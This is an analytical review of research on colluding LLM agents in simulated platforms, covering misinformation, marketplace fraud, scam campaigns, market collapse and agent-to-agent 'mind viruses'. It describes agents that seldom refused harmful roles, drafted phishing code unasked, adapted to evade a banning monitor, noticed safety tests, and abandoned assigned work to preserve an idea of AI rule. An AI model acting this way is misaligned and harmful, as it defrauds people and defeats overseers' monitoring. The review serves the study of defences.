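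### Giving the malicious agents a way to cooperate

OASIS had no means for agents to pursue a goal together, so Ren and colleagues added several. Malicious agents share a progress report that lists the likes, reposts, comments and views of the group's posts. After acting, each agent compares its past actions with what happened to the posts and writes up to five lessons, a step called *reflection*. The agents also read one another's lessons.

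The group can work in two ways:

- With a leader (*centralized* coordination), one agent looks at the group's progress and sends tasks to the malicious agents that are active at that moment.
- Without a leader (*decentralized* coordination), each agent can see which posts its partners wrote or reacted to, and decides for itself whether to support them.

A leaderless group is still coordinated because its members know their partners and share their progress and lessons. It differs from a group with a leader in who decides what to do.

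The malicious agents in the study must remain a minority, and they can't alter other agents' prompts, change the platform, or act so often that they would be trivial to detect. They don't know the platform's internal settings, but their instructions name the three factors that decide what it recommends: users' interests, how recent a post is, and whom users follow.

The malicious agents have advantages over the benign agents. Benign agents have a memory but no reflection step, partners or shared progress report. Malicious agents can also write plans and search for users, actions that aren't on the benign agents' list.

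### The two simulations

Each simulation had 900 benign and 100 malicious agents by default, and Ren and colleagues ran each experiment ten times. Each agent was active 2 percent of the time, so on average only two malicious agents acted per step.

Any two accounts had a 10 percent chance of being connected at the start, so each malicious account began with connections to about 90 benign accounts. A new fake account on a real platform would begin with none. The random network also had no celebrities with huge followings.

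On the simulated Twitter, malicious agents posted and promoted false stories. The published examples concern Covid-19. In the simulated shop, malicious sellers offered poor goods, and malicious buyers rated those goods high and honest sellers' goods low.

The agents in the shop transcripts showed mixed skill. In one transcript, the setup had already made a malicious seller's nine products low quality by giving each a production cost of half the normal amount, the lowest the rules allow. The agent wrote that it chose two products because they had high demand and low profit margins, and it raised their prices to increase sales. But all nine products had the same 60 percent margin, and higher prices usually reduce sales. In another transcript, a malicious buyer gave an honest seller one star, but its input had already told it to leave a low rating.

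Ren and colleagues measured harm only by how benign agents reacted to what malicious agents published. They counted likes, reposts and approving comments for misinformation, and sales, revenue and profit for the shop. A like is weak evidence of belief, because the benign agents' instructions allow them to like a post they merely find interesting. Unlike the researchers in the chatroom study, Ren and colleagues did not ask the agents what they had come to believe.

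### Groups with and without a leader

Leaderless groups did more harm than groups with a leader in both simulations. For misinformation, the researchers repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and got the same ranking. They published the results as graphs without exact values.

The researchers attribute this to leaderless agents behaving more diversely and so exploring more of the platform, while agents under one leader become more alike. This is plausible, since each agent sees a different feed and can react to it. But the researchers didn't vary diversity separately from leadership, and two features of the setup may have put the leader at a disadvantage.

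The leader sends tasks only to active agents, and few were active at any step. With 100 malicious agents and a 2 percent activation rate, the chance that the leader had at most one agent to instruct in a given step was about 40 percent (0.98¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹⁹). A leader that could call on all its members at once might do much better.

The leader's ability may also matter. If the leader ran on the same small model as its followers, as the setup suggests, its bad decisions would have affected the whole group, whereas a bad decision by an agent without a leader affects only that agent's actions.

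Learning from experience contributed to the harm, since groups of both kinds did significantly less damage without the reflection step. In an experiment where the platform labelled malicious posts, removing only the lessons shared by partners also reduced the damage. This is some evidence that cooperation matters, not just the number of malicious accounts.

A clearer test would compare the group with equally malicious agents that don't know one another. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Naples, the University of Southern California and Northwestern University, makes this comparison. Ten "operators" promoted a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary agents. In the first condition, the operators shared only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also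 proposed strategies every five steps, and a separate agent merged them into a common plan. The table gives averages over three runs of 50 steps.

| Measure | Shared goal only | Teammates known | Common plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' reposts that went to teammates' posts (%) | 82 | 96 | 94 |
| Similarity of what operators reposted (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Reposts by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
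| Comments by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Average number of posts in a chain of reposts and comments | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates works nearly as well as planning together. That holds for ties among the operators, but less well for their reach. Operators who only knew their teammates got 0.27 extra reposts per post, about three-fifths of the 0.44 extra for those who planned together.

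The groups with a common plan got the most reposts, which seems to conflict with the finding that leaderless groups do more harm. But the planning agent in this study merged suggestions from all the operators, while the leader in Ren and colleagues' study handed out tasks. A group's success may depend on whether members' own observations feed into the plan. This explanation is tentative because this study had only ten operators and three runs per condition.

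Orlando and colleagues also criticize earlier simulations of collusion for defining the coordination in advance. The objection also applies to the July 2025 study, in which Ren and colleagues write that patterns such as one agent posting a falsehood and others supporting it in the comments arise without explicit programming. The agents did work out the details themselves, but their instructions told them that they belonged to a malicious group and could work with its other members.

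### Does harm jump once there are more than ten malicious agents?

In their introduction, Ren and colleagues report a "phase transition", an abrupt change once a group passes a critical size. They write that adding one malicious agent reduces misinformation, while adding more than ten increases it significantly. They suggest that a single agent keeps steering the recommendation system towards its preferred content, at the expense of other false stories.

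In the paper's results section, likes, comments and reposts rose steadily as the number of malicious agents grew from 1 to 100, with the total number of starting posts held constant. Beyond a moderate group size, each extra agent added less. This pattern differs from a phase transition, which would show little effect at first and then a sudden rise.

The published measure also could not have shown the initial fall, because it counts only reactions to malicious agents' posts. Without any malicious agents it is zero, and adding one can only raise it. Showing that one malicious agent reduces misinformation would have required counting reactions to all false posts, whoever wrote them, and comparing the result with a run that had no malicious agents. The appendix contains no such run and no further experiment on group size, so the published evidence doesn't support the claim. The claim is also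 missing from the conclusion and from the abstract of the version listed by a machine learning conference, *When Autonomy Turns Rogue*.

The steady rise is better supported, though the comparison behind it may not be quite fair. Ren and colleagues say they kept the malicious agents' total interactions the same regardless of group size. But 100 agents active 2 percent of the time get two turns per step on average, while a single agent can get at most one. Unless the researchers lowered the larger group's activity rate or let the single agent do more in each turn, the larger group had twice as many chances to act. A single account active at every step would also come close to breaking the study's rule against suspiciously frequent activity.

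### Advance warnings, labels and bans

Ren and colleagues tried three measures that a platform could take.

An *advance warning*, or *prebunking*, prepares users for a falsehood before they see it. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* distinguishes messages that explain common misleading arguments from messages that state the scientific consensus. The main text of the collusion study describes its warning as factual content about common false themes, but the wording in the appendix contains only general advice to check sources, look for evidence and be aware of one's own biases. The software added this advice to the benign agents' instructions.

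*Labelling* marks a post after publication. Halfway through the simulation, the software put a warning, without an explanation, on every post by a malicious agent. Ren and colleagues call this *debunking*, a term that misinformation researchers use both for warnings added after publication and for refutations, which explain why a claim is wrong.

Under *banning*, the software blocked any further action by accounts that GPT-4 judged to be spreading misinformation. GPT-4 judged accounts every ten steps, after summarizing the views they had expressed in their recent posts and comments.

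Labels worked best, followed by bans and then advance warnings. After the labels appeared, misinformation spread more slowly and the malicious sellers' profits stopped growing. Ren and colleagues reported these effects, like the leadership results, only in graphs.

The researchers acknowledge that the strong result for labels comes from ideal conditions. The software could identify the malicious accounts without error, so it labelled all their posts and no one else's. A real platform would miss some posts and mislabel others. The Twitter label also advised users not to like, share or comment on the post, and the study counts those actions as harm. A language model trained to follow instructions may have followed this advice without judging whether the story was true.

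Later corrections also seem to work better than advance warnings on people, but the gap is much smaller. In *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, an online experiment with 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland, both reduced vulnerability to misinformation, and corrections were slightly more effective.

Ren and colleagues divided the 1,000 agents into ten groups and report GPT-4's average accuracy at every second check. These figures make the bans look more accurate than they were, because 90 percent of the agents were benign and a detector that never banned anyone would be right 90 percent of the time.

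| Check | Accuracy (%) | Mistakes per 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 94.7 | 5.3 |
| 4th | 93.8 | 6.2 |
| 6th | 92.6 | 7.4 |
| 8th | 91.9 | 8.1 |
| 10th | 91.3 | 8.7 |

By the tenth check, GPT-4 made only 1.3 fewer mistakes per 100 agents than a detector that banned no one. Its accuracy of 91.3 percent doesn't show how many of those mistakes were missed malicious agents and how many were banned benign ones. GPT-4 could have caught 13 percent of the malicious agents without banning any benign ones, or caught all of them while banning nearly one benign agent in ten.

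Ren and colleagues report that recall, the share of malicious agents caught, fell over time, but they give no false-alarm rate. False alarms seem likely because GPT-4 judged opinions rather than intentions. A benign agent that believed and repeated a false story would look much like the agent that wrote it.

Banning may also have been slow. If the checks rotated through the ten groups, an agent in the last group could act for 100 steps before its first check. Ren and colleagues don't say whether a banned account's earlier posts stayed online, where others could still repost them.

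The malicious groups adapted to both labels and bans. Ren and colleagues conclude that traditional interventions fail as agents adapt, but this overstates their results. Labels, the most traditional of the three measures, slowed the misinformation and stopped the growth of fraudulent profits even though the groups adapted. The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that a detector tested only before the group reacts to it will look better than it later proves to be.

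The researchers also suggest looking for clusters of accounts instead of judging each account alone. They sorted the 1,000 agents into 20 clusters by the similarity of their reflections, and one of the three clusters they describe consisted mainly of malicious agents. But malicious agents write their reflections under instructions to keep spreading misinformation, so their texts would probably look alike even if they never cooperated. A real platform couldn't read these private reflections unless it ran the agents itself, so it would have to find clusters from public behavior, such as who reposts whom.

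## Financial fraud by cooperating agents

The misinformation and shop simulations measured harm by likes, reposts and sales. Ren and colleagues' fraud study of November 2025, published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, measures it more directly by counting the benign agents that fall for a scam. Ten malicious agents post scams on the simulated platform, draw some of the 100 benign agents into private chats and try to get them to pay.

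### From a public post to a payment

Ren and colleagues took 28 kinds of fraud from the Stanford fraud taxonomy, covering investments, consumer products, jobs, prizes and grants, invented debts, charity, and relationships such as romance. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the scam posts. Each simulation started with 140 of them, assigned at random to the malicious agents.

The researchers divide a fraud into three stages:

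1. In the *first contact*, a malicious agent posts a lure in public or looks for vulnerable users.
2. In the *trust-building* stage, the conversation moves to private messages. Accomplices can vouch for the fraudster in public comments or contact the same person themselves.
3. In the *payment request*, the fraudster asks for money, sometimes with accomplices adding pressure in the role of a relative or an official.

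Two published transcripts show why the middle stage matters. In one, the fraudster goes through all three stages and succeeds. In the other, it asks for money while the target is still wary, and the target never pays.

The benign agents ran on Qwen-2.5-32B except in tests of other victim models. Each had a personality and an invented bank card with a balance. Their instructions listed transferring money, clicking links and handing over personal information as ordinary actions, and didn't warn about fraud. Unlike in the misinformation study, every agent acted at every step. These choices make fraud easier than it would be on a real platform, so the fraud rates are more useful for comparing models and defences than for predicting losses.

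### Counting victims and counting conversations

The study has two main measures:

- population fraud rate = (number of benign agents defrauded) / (number of benign agents)
- conversation fraud rate = (number of private conversations that end in fraud) / (number of private conversations between a benign and a malicious agent)

Suppose there are ten benign agents and two fraudsters. Each fraudster chats with Ann, who pays both, and one also chats with Bob, who refuses. Two of the three conversations ended in fraud, so the conversation rate is 67 percent, but there is only one victim, so the population rate is 10 percent. If Carl then sends money in response to a public post, the population rate rises to 20 percent and the conversation rate stays the same.

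Ren and colleagues discuss success in terms of money transfers, but their definitions leave unclear whether clicking a link or giving away a PIN also counts as fraud.

### Results by model

The researchers tested 16 models as fraudsters, one of them in two modes. The table shows some of the results. The capability score, scaled from 0 to 1, combines tests of coding, reasoning, mathematics and other skills.

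| Fraudsters' model | Capability score | Population fraud rate (%) | Conversation fraud rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 41.0 | 60.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 17.0 | 64.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, without thinking | 0.82 | 17.0 or 11.0 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.73 | 11.0 | 45.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 0.70 | 10.0 | 52.9 |
| o4-mini | 0.96 | 6.0 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 | 5.0 | 21.1 |
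| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 4.0 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5, 72 billion | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The figure for Claude 4 Sonnet is 17.0 percent in the main results but 11 percent in the appendix, which lists a safety score of 0.89. The lower figure is probably right, since it matches the 11.0 percent in the laboratory's own risk report, discussed below.

DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about equally persuasive in private, but R1 had more than twice as many victims. The researchers attribute this to R1 being better at spreading its scams in public. Its agents wrote 396 posts and 1,548 comments, compared with 204 posts and 193 comments for GPT-4o, and this activity kept bringing the scams back into other agents' feeds. Posting a lot was not enough by itself, since Qwen-2.5 72B wrote more posts than R1 (534) but only 113 comments, and defrauded two agents.

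According to the published counts, fraudsters reached more benign agents in private chats with R1 as their model than with DeepSeek-V3. With V3, 16 of the 100 benign agents chatted privately with at least one fraudster. Ten of them talked to one fraudster, four to two and two to three, which makes 24 pairs. Eleven successes in 24 conversations would give V3's conversation rate of 45.8 percent, and eleven victims among the 100 benign agents would give its population rate of 11 percent. With R1, 75 benign agents chatted privately with at least one fraudster, and 41 of them talked to two or more.

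R1's contacts add up to at least 147 pairs. If each pair again counts as one conversation, about 88 conversations ended in fraud. There were only 41 victims, so the average victim would have paid more than one fraudster. R1's conversation rate therefore reflects repeated fraud against the same agents as well as its ability to persuade new ones.

### Capability and refusal

Ren and colleagues conclude that success at fraud "correlates strongly" with general capability. This fits the weaker models well. The Llama and Qwen-2.5 models started private chats, but none of those chats led to a successful fraud, and the models' few victims sent money in response to public posts.

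Among the stronger models, capability is a poor predictor of the number of victims. R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same capability score but had 41, 17 and 5 victims respectively. The most capable model tested, o4-mini, had six. Across all 17 published pairs of scores, the correlation between capability and population fraud rate is about 0.53, so capability accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in fraud rate.

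Few models refused to take part. Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers call the most conservative of the other models, refused in only 0.3 percent of cases. The researchers counted a refusal when an agent did nothing or stepped outside the permitted actions, so an agent that posted harmless messages instead of scams would count as compliant. Even so, these models did carry out frauds, and their safety training did not stop them when they were told to play a harmful role over many steps.

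### How much the results vary between runs

DeepSeek-V3 was the standard fraudster in most of the follow-up tests, so the same set-up of ten V3 fraudsters and 100 Qwen-2.5-32B victims appears several times. Its population fraud rate should be roughly the same each time, but it ranges from 11.0 to 18.0 percent:

| Test | V3's population fraud rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Comparison of models; comparison of victims | 11.0 |
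| Ratio of fraudsters to benign agents | 12.0 |
| Size of the simulation, after 50 steps | 13.0 |
| Size of the simulation, after 100 steps | 18.0 |
| Comments by accomplices; labels; bans; shared warnings | 15.0 |

Some of this probably comes from differences in length, because victims accumulate over time. The rest may be chance. The researchers set the models to always choose their most likely output, but the random network, the assignment of posts and the order of events can still vary. They publish no error bars and mention repeated runs only for the monitor that bans accounts, which they ran ten times.

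V3's conversation rate is 45.8 percent whether the population rate is 11, 12 or 15. Separate runs are unlikely to agree so exactly, so the researchers may have carried the figure over from one run to another.

These variations suggest that, in the results that follow, a difference of a few victims may be chance, but a difference of 20 is very unlikely to be.

### What private coordination adds

Ren and colleagues tested whether cooperation matters by running R1 twice, changing only whether the malicious agents could share information privately and coordinate their strategies. The population fraud rate was 41.0 percent with private coordination and 17.0 percent without it, and the conversation rate was 60.2 percent with it and 35.0 percent without it.

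The 24 extra victims are well outside the range of V3's results and are the clearest evidence in the study that coordination among malicious agents increases harm, but they come from one pair of runs with one model. The agents without a private channel could presumably see one another's public posts, so the comparison measures the effect of private coordination, not of cooperation as a whole.

In one transcript, a malicious agent took the lead and used the channel to tell its accomplices to play relatives or authorities. They suggested their own tactics and contacted new targets. No one had assigned it to lead, although the system prompt told all the agents that they belonged to a malicious group. R1 agents also drafted code for a phishing website, even though their instructions called only for text.

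Coordination in public was less common. About 15 percent of posts by R1 agents received a comment from at least one accomplice, compared with about 9 percent for V3. The researchers treat this difference as a sign that collusion leads to more fraud, but the two models differ in many other ways. The test with and without private coordination is much better evidence.

Ren and colleagues also studied how malicious groups fail. They had Qwen3-235B check samples of 20 to 33 cases per model for eleven kinds of failure, such as repeating a finished step or drifting away from the task. It found needless repetition in 20 of 23 cases for Qwen-2.5 72B and 14 of 20 for GPT-4o, but in only 3 of 33 for R1. R1's advantage may therefore come partly from a general ability to keep track of long tasks.

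### Longer conversations

Fraud became more likely as private conversations went on. With R1, 10.8 percent of conversations had ended in fraud within 5 rounds and 60.2 percent within 40. Ren and colleagues suggest that long dialogues may weaken the victim's ability to recognize fraud.

The fraud rate would rise with conversation length even if victims stayed equally alert, because every round gives the fraudster another chance. If the chance of success is h in each round, the share of conversations that end in fraud within n rounds is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. R1's rate of 10.8 percent after 5 rounds gives an h of about 2.3 percent. The table compares the published rates with those a constant h would produce.

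| Rounds | R1: published (%) | R1: constant risk (%) | Claude 4 Sonnet: published (%) | Claude 4 Sonnet: constant risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 26.5 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 19.4 |
| 20 | 37.3 | 36.7 | 45.9 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 43.3 | 49.6 | 45.9 | 47.6 |
| 40 | 60.2 | 59.9 | 76.5 | 57.7 |

For R1, a constant risk predicts the final figure almost exactly, so its results don't suggest that victims became less careful. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded more often than a constant risk predicts, which is some evidence for the researchers' explanation, though its rate stayed flat between rounds 20 and 30 and then jumped. Either way, ending a suspicious conversation early would prevent most of the fraud.

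### Stronger victims

All the results so far come from victims running on Qwen-2.5-32B, a model that was easy to fool. The researchers kept V3 as the fraudster and changed the model behind the benign agents:

| Victims' model | Population fraud rate (%) | Conversation fraud rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 32 billion | 11.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen-2.5, 72 billion | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

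The drop from 11 victims to 4 might be partly chance, but the conversation rate also fell by a large amount. When fraudsters and victims ran on the same model, the fraudsters failed in every private conversation.

R1's 41 percent is therefore the result of a strong model attacking a much weaker one. Ren and colleagues did not test R1 against equally capable victims, and none of the experiments used human victims, so the study can't show how a group of R1 agents would do against either. The danger seems greatest where people or companies run small, cheap models as agents and give them access to money.

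### The number of fraudsters and the size of the population

In another test, the researchers kept ten V3 fraudsters and increased the number of benign agents. They conclude that a lower share of malicious agents "significantly mitigates" harm. The rates do fall, but the number of victims doesn't fall with them:

| Benign agents | Population fraud rate (%) | Victims | Conversation fraud rate (%) |
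|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.0 | 12 | 45.8 |
| 200 | 7.5 | 15 | 45.2 |
| 500 | 1.4 | 7 | 20.6 |

When the number of benign agents doubled, the fraudsters found three more victims. If ten fraudsters always defrauded 12 agents, the rate would fall to 6.0 percent among 200 agents and 2.4 percent among 500 simply because there were more agents. Only the last row shows fewer than 12 victims, and the difference between 7 and 12 could be due to chance.

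If it isn't, the cause seems to lie in the conversations. Seven successes at a rate of 20.6 percent imply about 34 conversations, no fewer than in the smaller groups. The fraudsters apparently reached as many agents as before but persuaded fewer of them. They may have spread their effort over more targets and held shorter chats, but there are no published figures on chat length in this test.

Making the simulation ten times larger while keeping the ratio of fraudsters to benign agents at one to ten slowed the fraud at first. With 100 fraudsters and 1,000 benign agents, the population fraud rate was 7.4 percent after 50 steps, compared with 13.0 percent in the small simulation. By step 100 the rates were 16.5 percent (165 victims) and 18.0 percent (18 victims). Ren and colleagues infer that size affects how quickly the harm spreads but not how far it eventually goes. Measurements at only two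 points in time can't establish that. The large simulation's rate rose by 9.1 percentage points in the second half, against 5.0 in the small one, so it might well have gone higher if the run had continued.

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026), a later study led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, examined the same question with more sizes and a different kind of harm. It simulated agents that talk on a social network and trade in a shared market for 30 days. In the main scenario, malicious agents promote an asset to push up its price. The researchers count a collapse when harmful information reaches a large part of the society and prices or liquidity (the ease of trading) also come under severe stress.

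They looked for the share of malicious agents at which a collapse becomes as likely as not. It fell from 4.7 percent in a society of 100 agents to 2.2 percent in one of 2,000, while the number of malicious agents it represents rose from about 5 to 44. Over the six sizes tested, the relation is roughly:

- critical share ∝ N^(−0.222)
- critical number ∝ N^(0.778)

Here N is the number of agents, and doubling it lowers the critical share by about 14 percent and raises the critical number by about 71 percent. When the researchers kept the number of malicious agents fixed, the damage became less severe as the society grew, much as the fraud rate fell in the ratio test.

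The two studies disagree about the effect of population size when the share of harmful agents stays fixed. In the fraud simulation, a tenfold larger population did slightly better at both points in time, while in the market simulation larger societies collapsed more easily. The kind of harm may explain the difference. Fraud takes one victim at a time, so in a larger population a fixed share of fraudsters has proportionally more potential victims. A market collapse affects everyone through the price, and every agent that joins in adds to the pressure on the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that letting information reach more agents also made collapse easier, but making agents more inclined to follow others changed little. Their thresholds for a collapse are settings of the simulator, so the 2.2 percent figure doesn't carry over to real markets.

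### Labels, bans and shared warnings

Ren and colleagues tested three defences against V3 fraudsters, and two of them also against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned off. The published tests of labels and bans do not include R1, the most successful fraudster. Each cell gives the percentage rate without the defence, then with it.

| Defence | Fraudsters' model | Population fraud rate | Conversation fraud rate |
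|---|---|---|---|
| Warning labels | DeepSeek-V3 | 15.0 → 10.0 | 45.8 → 50.0 |
| Warning labels | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.0 → 8.0 | 52.9 → 46.2 |
| Banning accounts | DeepSeek-V3 | 15.0 → 3.0 | 45.8 → 6.7 |
| Banning accounts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.0 → 2.0 | 52.9 → 16.7 |
| Warnings shared by all benign agents | DeepSeek-V3 | 15.0 → 2.0 | 45.8 → 12.5 |

As in the misinformation study, the software labeled every malicious post halfway through the simulation, identifying the malicious accounts without error. It also added a warning of a possible scam to private chats with malicious agents. The effect was still small, and V3's conversation rate even rose.

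Ren and colleagues call the rise from 45.8 to 50.0 percent a dangerous signal that V3 agents can adapt to warnings, but the sample is too small to support this. If V3 had about 24 private conversations, as the contact counts suggest, the rise is from 11 successes to 12. Warnings could also raise the success rate without any adaptation, by driving off the more cautious targets and leaving the gullible ones in the chat.

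The labels may have achieved so little because they started late. In the test of simulation size, V3 had defrauded 13 of its 18 victims by step 50 of 100. If the timing was similar here, most of the victims had already paid when the labels appeared.

A monitor, also running on V3, judged accounts from summaries of their public activity, as GPT-4 did in the misinformation study, and banned those it found suspicious enough. This reduced V3's victims from 15 to 3. The monitor's precision was 1.0, meaning every account it banned was malicious, and its recall was 0.745, meaning it caught about three-quarters of the malicious accounts.

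This record is much better than GPT-4's, but the task was probably easier, because benign agents in this simulation hardly ever ask strangers for money or post urgent financial offers. Real people do both, such as when they raise money for a sick relative or advertise a course.

No benign accounts were wrongly banned in ten runs with 100 benign agents each, but a sample of 1,000 accounts is too small to rule out a wrongful-ban rate as high as about 0.3 percent. On a platform with a million honest users, that rate would mean 3,000 wrongful bans.

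The monitor had trouble detecting malicious accounts that usually behaved well. One malicious agent wrote mostly about art and charity, with occasional urgent requests for money, and the monitor classified it as benign even though it had mentioned the requests in its own summary. The monitor saw only public activity, so it could not act on what fraudsters said in private.

In a further test, the experimenters banned a fifth of the malicious agents in each of five rounds, and the remaining ones read the banned accounts' public posts and adjusted their behavior. The monitor's recall fell from about 90 to about 75 percent, still without false alarms. Ren and colleagues report a recall of 0.745 in their main results, which is closer to the figure after adaptation than to the one before it, and they don't explain the difference.

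**Shared warnings.** The third defence changed the instructions of some or all benign agents so that they would post a warning, tell others privately or pass on advice once they noticed or fell for a fraud. The number of victims fell from 15 to 2 when every benign agent took part, and by nearly as much when half did.

The new instructions also told agents that fraud existed, which might be enough to make them careful even without sharing warnings. The result for half participation suggests that this is not the whole explanation. If the instructions protected only the agents that received them, the other half would have lost money at the old rate, and the population fraud rate would have been about 8.5 percent. The actual rate was close to the rate under full participation, so the warnings seem to have protected agents that had no special instructions. The defence needs no monitor and no access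 to private messages, but on an open platform it depends on other people's agents being willing to share warnings. Fraudsters could also post false warnings about honest users, which the researchers did not test.

### The laboratory's risk report

The fraud experiment first appeared in July 2025 in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a survey of dangerous abilities in 18 models. That report and the fraud paper use the same design and give nearly all the same figures, including the effect of private coordination. They share authors and present one set of results, so their agreement is not evidence that another laboratory would get the same findings.

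The report adds a few models. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B's population rate fell from 6.0 to 5.0 percent, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 4.0 to 6.0 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 10.0 to 17.0 percent. Reasoning therefore had no consistent effect on fraud across these models.

Shanghai AI Lab places models in a green, yellow or red zone for most dangers in the report. Green means that routine deployment with monitoring is acceptable, yellow calls for stronger safeguards, and red means suspending development or deployment. For self-replication, in which an agent copies itself to other machines, the lab proposes that a safety score below 0.4 trigger a warning. It assigns no zone for collusion, marking the entry "N/A", even though the researchers describe R1 as the most dangerous model in the fraud test.

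The laboratory did not assign collusion a risk zone because it considers collusion a systemic risk, which depends on people and institutions as well as on the model. A threshold based on a model's abilities alone would leave most of that out. The experiments support this argument, since the same V3 fraudsters claimed between 1 and 18 victims per 100 benign agents, depending on the victims' model and the length of the simulation. However, the same reasoning would apply to persuasion, where the outcome depends just as much on the person, and the laboratory did assign a zone there. The report's summary that no model crosses a red line therefore doesn't cover fraud by groups of agents.

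The researchers name several limits of the simulation, including that it lacks the identity checks and other obstacles of real payment systems. They also say they did not test varying shares of malicious agents or cooperation across several platforms.

The laboratory has since updated the report. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) reassesses cyber attacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication with newer models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Collusion remains in the table of risks but still has no risk level, and the list of changes includes no new fraud experiment.

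## Whether the results hold for newer models and real agent populations

The studies above took place in simulations or small tests that the researchers controlled. Agents in ordinary use run on newer models, usually have jobs to do, and can access real files and money. Some of these differences cause the studies to overstate the harm that would occur in ordinary use, while others cause them to understate it.

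### How the simulations differ from agents in use

Experiments on older models such as GPT-3.5 or Qwen-2.5 probably overstate how readily a current agent would go along with harm. In tests by Hagag and colleagues, for instance, GPT-5.4 teams completed far fewer harmful browser tasks than GPT-4o teams. But older models were also weaker attackers. In the fraud study, groups running on the weaker models never succeeded at fraud in a private conversation, while groups running on DeepSeek-R1 often did. A current model attacking agents that run on a small, cheap one could therefore do more damage than experiments with older attackers suggest.

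The 2026 study led from the Chinese University of Hong Kong found that newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 are still vulnerable to false claims.

Nearly every experiment also began with an agent that the researchers had altered or told to be harmful. The results therefore don't measure how often agents turn harmful in use, and treating them as a forecast would greatly overstate the risk. This design misses harm that arises when agents pursue ordinary goals, so it understates that risk.

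Most experiments ran all the agents on the same model. This probably overstates how far harm would spread on an open platform, where agents have different owners and run on different models. Using one model is a fair test for a company that runs a whole team of agents on one model.

Language models judged many of the outcomes, and *PsySafe*'s judge slightly underrated the danger. A judge that runs on the same model as the agents may also fail to recognize the same harms, which would lower the measured rates further. The size of this bias in the other studies is unknown.

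The simulated platforms had no real tools or money. The fraud simulation had no identity checks, which makes theft easier than it would be in practice. But its fraud rates don't measure the harm each successful fraud would cause outside a simulation, such as lost savings or files.

Models may also notice that they are in a test. In June 2026, Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, reported that several Chinese models had begun to do so. According to the South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026), their ability rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, scored 60 percent on this ability, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety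 tests*.

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in use, but in a simulated society the effect could be the opposite. An agent told to swindle others may do so more willingly if it treats the platform as fiction, and a victim may be more careless with invented money. Counting how often agents remark that the platform isn't real would help show which effect is stronger.

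### Ideas that agents pass on to one another

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested spread between agents on much newer models. It defines a "mind virus" as an idea or goal that leads any agent holding it to pass it on. The study is not Chinese; its researchers work at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, or in its fellowship programme, and the models tested include some of Anthropic's own.

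In the first experiment, six agents shared a software project and took jobs from a common list. The researchers altered the system prompt of one agent, which could send messages but not touch the project's files. The other five had ordinary instructions, so the idea could reach them only through messages or through what other agents wrote afterwards. *Evil Geniuses* and *PsySafe* did not separate altered from unaltered agents in this way in their main results.

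Each agent ran for 30 turns and kept notes for itself. A model judge then read each agent's notes and counted the agent as converted only if the notes clearly argued for the idea. Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The other two were that one country should dominate the world and that AI should rule over people. An automated search had selected versions of each idea that spread well, so the results show what an attacker could achieve with some effort rather than what happens in ordinary conversation.

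The harmless ideas spread more easily. The idea that AI should rule spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In one Gemini run, the agents stopped their programming work, wrote manifestos into the project and set up scripts to preserve the idea. The agents sent commands to an outside system in only one of 20 trials.

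The converted Gemini agents also often discussed how to win over or shut out the agents that had not converted. Some of these discussions were between two agents that both started with ordinary instructions. The platform simulations by Ren and colleagues could not have shown this, because their malicious agents were malicious from the beginning.

Much of the spread came directly from the altered agent. When it could message only one other agent, which could reach the rest, the idea usually did not spread past that second agent. This agrees with *NetSafe*, in which an attacker at the end of a chain did the least damage to the group's answers.

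### How far an idea travels

The second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation, so an agent could carry an idea forward only by writing it into its files. The software paired converted agents with new ones, in some tests for ten steps.

If each converted agent meets k new agents and converts each one with probability p, it converts k × p of them on average. The idea therefore keeps spreading if k is greater than 1/p.

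The researchers also tested "action" viruses in these chains, which lead an agent to do something specific, such as saving an advertisement to a file or deleting a user's files. The table shows what happened when carriers met new agents, split by whether the carrier had stored the virus text in its standing instructions, which the software loads at every start, or elsewhere.

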